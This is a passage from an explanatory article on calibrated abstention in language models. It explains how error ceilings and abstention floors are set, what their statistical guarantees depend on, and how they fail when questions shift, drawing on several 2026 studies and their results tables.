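| 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8/20 = 40% |

At the threshold of 9, the system would answer nine of the 19 questions, get one of those wrong, and withhold four of the model's 12 right answers.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability: the calibration questions and the next user's question must be equally likely to have come in any order. Suppose the developer could choose the lowest threshold that allows at most two errors among all 20 questions, the 19 used for calibration and the new one. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the chance that it is one of those errors is at most 2 in 20, or 10%. The developer doesn't know whether the model will get the new question right, so the "+ 1" in the formula counts it as an error. The real threshold is therefore at least as strict as the hypothetical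 one, and a stricter threshold can't add errors.

The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy or the quality of its scores. If the model were nearly always wrong, or if its scores were random, the threshold would rise until the system answered few questions or none.

With fewer than nine calibration questions, the formula gives a value above 10% even if the model makes no errors, so a system with a 10% ceiling must decline every question. A 1% ceiling requires at least 99 calibration questions.

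Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemini Pro with puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, and set a 10% ceiling on wrong answers. With 15 calibration questions, the system declined about half of the test questions on average, because the formula allows no errors among those 15. With 20 it allows one, and abstention fell to about 12%. With 3,200, abstention was again about 12%, and wrong answers made up about 8% of all questions. When they used the probability of the response as the score, which was a poorer score, errors stayed within the ceiling but the system had to decline 22% of questions.

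This guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that limit this risk. The ceiling limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so the error rate among the answers it gives can be higher. In the invented example, one of the nine answers given was wrong, which is 11%.

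### A ceiling for the answers users see

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the share of wrong answers among those the system gives to a set ceiling. For each possible threshold, they count the calibration answers that would pass and how many of these are wrong, then calculate an upper confidence limit, a figure that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. The system uses the most lenient threshold whose upper confidence limit is at or below the ceiling. If none qualifies, the method reports that the ceiling is unattainable.

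A short run of correct answers is weak evidence of a low error rate. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, a developer would need 59 correct answers in a row.

Dong and Shinnou applied the method to seven open models, using semantic entropy as the score. They randomly split the TriviaQA questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows the results for a 5% ceiling, averaged over the splits that produced a threshold.

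| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Divisions with no threshold | Questions answered | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 72% | 4.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 0 | 57% | 3.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 0 | 67% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 4 | 39% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 | 30% | 5.7% |

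The first six models had similar error rates under the ceiling, but the share of questions they answered ranged from 24% to 72%. These figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B lost about 23% of its right answers and Qwen2.5-3B about 73%. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences. Qwen2.5-14B was the most accurate model but answered fewer questions than Llama, presumably because semantic entropy separated its right and wrong answers less well.

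Vicuna-7B's 5.7% is above the ceiling and comes from the only division that produced a threshold. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the method will rarely issue a threshold that is too lenient, and counts issuing none as a success. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) shows that if a method may fail with probability δ and issues a guarantee with probability *q*, the chance that an issued guarantee is wrong can be as high as δ/*q*. With δ at 10% and a guarantee issued 14% of the time, that is 71%. On another dataset, Vicuna-13B got a threshold in 14 of 100 divisions, and its average error rate in those was 5.5%. The version that Dong and Shinnou tested also searched the thresholds more freely than their theorem allows, which may have contributed to the error rates above the ceiling.

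A developer who gets a guarantee only after many attempts should therefore distrust it. Changing the model or the score until the method yields a guarantee would create the same problem.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer marks answers, because lenient marking makes an error ceiling easier to meet without making the answers more reliable. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer, and their models were wrong on only 9–17% of TriviaQA questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, required an exact match, and five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were wrong on 44% on average. The two studies used partly different models, but much of the gap probably comes from the marking.

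Guarantees were hard to obtain with the stricter marking. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error target, with targets of up to 20%. The best method issued a guarantee for 80 of them, and in all 80 the error rate on the test questions stayed within the target. But most of the 80 were for a data-extraction task on which the models were rarely wrong. On NQ Open, a version of Natural Questions, no combination received a guarantee, and the five smaller models were wrong 80% of the time.

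The same approach can combine several models. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, describes a system that checks whether quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith are accurate. The system compares seven outputs, some from different model families, and abstains when they disagree too much. It abstained on 44% of the quotations and was right on 94% of those it judged. Using different families should help catch errors that a single model repeats, though all the models can still share a misconception.

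### When the questions change

A ceiling on the error rate holds only while users' questions resemble the calibration questions. Suppose a system is wrong on 3% of its answers about popular science and 40% of its answers about local history, and abstains at the same rate on both. If 10% of the calibration questions were about local history, its overall error rate is 6.7%, below a 10% ceiling. If local history then grows to half of the questions, the error rate rises to 21.5%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Even before the change, the ceiling did not protect people who asked only about local history, since 40% of the answers they received were wrong.

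Kotte tested such changes by calibrating the threshold on one dataset, such as TriviaQA, and using it on another, such as NQ Open. The error rate among the answers given exceeded the 10% ceiling in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each result did no better at any of the seven speeds tested. In the few runs that stayed within the ceiling, the system abstained on nearly every question.

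Faster adjustment can't fully solve this, because the system learns whether an answer was right only when it gives one. If the questions change so that its next answers are wrong, it finds out only after the user has seen them. Kotte proves that, under arbitrary change, a system with only this feedback can't guarantee that it will stay within its ceiling if it ever answers. A monitor that also received results for withheld answers stayed within the ceiling in all 16 transfers. For closed-book questions, someone would have to mark the withheld answers too to provide those results.

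Weaker guarantees are possible if the change is limited. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) assume that the mix of questions changes but the chance of a correct answer to any given question doesn't. They also try to guarantee a minimum share of questions answered. If no threshold meets both targets, their method issues no guarantee. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued a guarantee in 583 when given the exact change in the mix, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change from data. None of these guarantees failed. In a test with real data, it issued no guarantee when the questions changed from ones about Wikipedia passages to ones about news articles.

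Changes to the system can also invalidate a threshold. Many systems generate several outputs and return the one with the highest score, which favours wrong outputs that happen to score well. *Certified by Abstention* tested this on mathematics problems. A threshold calibrated on single outputs no longer carried a guarantee. Recalibrating on the selected outputs restored the guarantee, but coverage fell sharply in every case except one as the number of outputs grew.

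### A ceiling of zero

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. It assumes that one rule in a known set of candidates answers every question correctly. The system sees some examples, discards every rule that conflicts with them, and answers a new question only if all the remaining rules agree.

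Suppose a drug is safe up to some whole number of milligrams between 1 and 10, and the learner has seen that 4 mg is safe and 7 mg is not. The limit must be 4, 5 or 6. The learner can answer without risk of error for doses up to 4 mg and from 7 mg upwards, but must abstain on 5 and 6. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy guaranteed never to err can answer more questions. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of questions the learner must decline shrinks towards zero as it sees more examples.

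With infinitely many candidate rules, the learner may have to abstain on every question. Suppose each question is a point on a circle, each rule is a straight line with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and the right answer is "yes" for every point. However many points the learner has seen, some line still separates the next point from all of them. The rules that fit the earlier answers therefore disagree about the next point, and the learner must abstain.

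Birthdays cause a similar problem even with a finite number of rules, because they follow no pattern. A learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every person whose birthday it hasn't seen, however capable it is.

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) describes a limit in formal logic that no amount of training can remove. In a consistent formal theory that can express ordinary arithmetic, some sentences are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. If such a program existed, the sentences it answered "yes" to would form a computable set containing every provable sentence and no refutable one, which a classical theorem rules out.

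The difficulty is deciding when to stop searching. A program can search for a proof and a refutation of a sentence at the same time, and it will eventually find one if either exists. If neither exists, the search never ends, so the program never outputs "I don't know". If it stops early to abstain, it will miss some sentences it could have settled by continuing.

This result rules out a system that is never wrong and answers every question a formal theory can settle, but it has little bearing on everyday facts. A finite list of birthdays fits in a table, so computability doesn't prevent a system from getting every birthday on the list right. Imamura also says that the theorem gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate.

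### Which questions suit a floor?

An abstention floor makes the most sense where every model should abstain the same amount. The table compares three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Abstention needed from a perfect judge | What a guarantee needs | Right answers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer must come from a document, but there is none | 100% with any model | A check for the document | Those the model would have given from memory |
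| No right answer exists | 100% with any model | A signal that detects such questions | Those to answerable questions that look similar |
| An answer exists, but the model may not know it | Less as the model learns more | Marked answers from that model | Those withheld to meet the floor or ceiling |

Missing documents are the easiest case, because the developer can check for them without consulting the model. A rule that blocks every answer without a document gives a floor of 100% in these cases. This could suit a legal service that must cite its sources, but it would make a general assistant much less useful. The check is harder when a document is on the right topic but lacks the answer. Hintsanen's gate let GPT-4o-mini answer two of ten such questions.

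For questions with no right answer, the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues can guarantee a minimum rate of abstention whatever the model's capability, if the developer counts every answer as an error. With 99 such questions for calibration, the developer would choose a threshold at which the system answers at most nine. The system would then decline at least 90% of new questions from the same source, on average over calibration sets, because (9 + 1)/100 is 10%. The share of answerable questions it also declines would depend on how well the score detects unanswerable ones. If the score could not tell the two apart, that share would be about 90%.

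A floor on abstention is least suited to questions about facts a model lacks, because another model may answer the same questions reliably. Suppose a regulator requires every model to decline 40% of questions about birthdays. A model that can answer 95% of them correctly must withhold at least 35 correct answers in every 100 questions. A model that can answer only 20% correctly may still answer 60, and at least 40 of those answers will be wrong.

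No single minimum abstention rate would suit even one group of models. Kotte calculates that to keep errors to 10% of the answers given, the five smaller models would have to decline at least 38% of TriviaQA questions and 78% of NQ Open questions on average, even if they could perfectly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was wrong on 70% of NQ Open, so its minimum there is lower, at 67%. An error ceiling can accommodate such differences, provided the developer recalibrates for each model and each new mix of questions.
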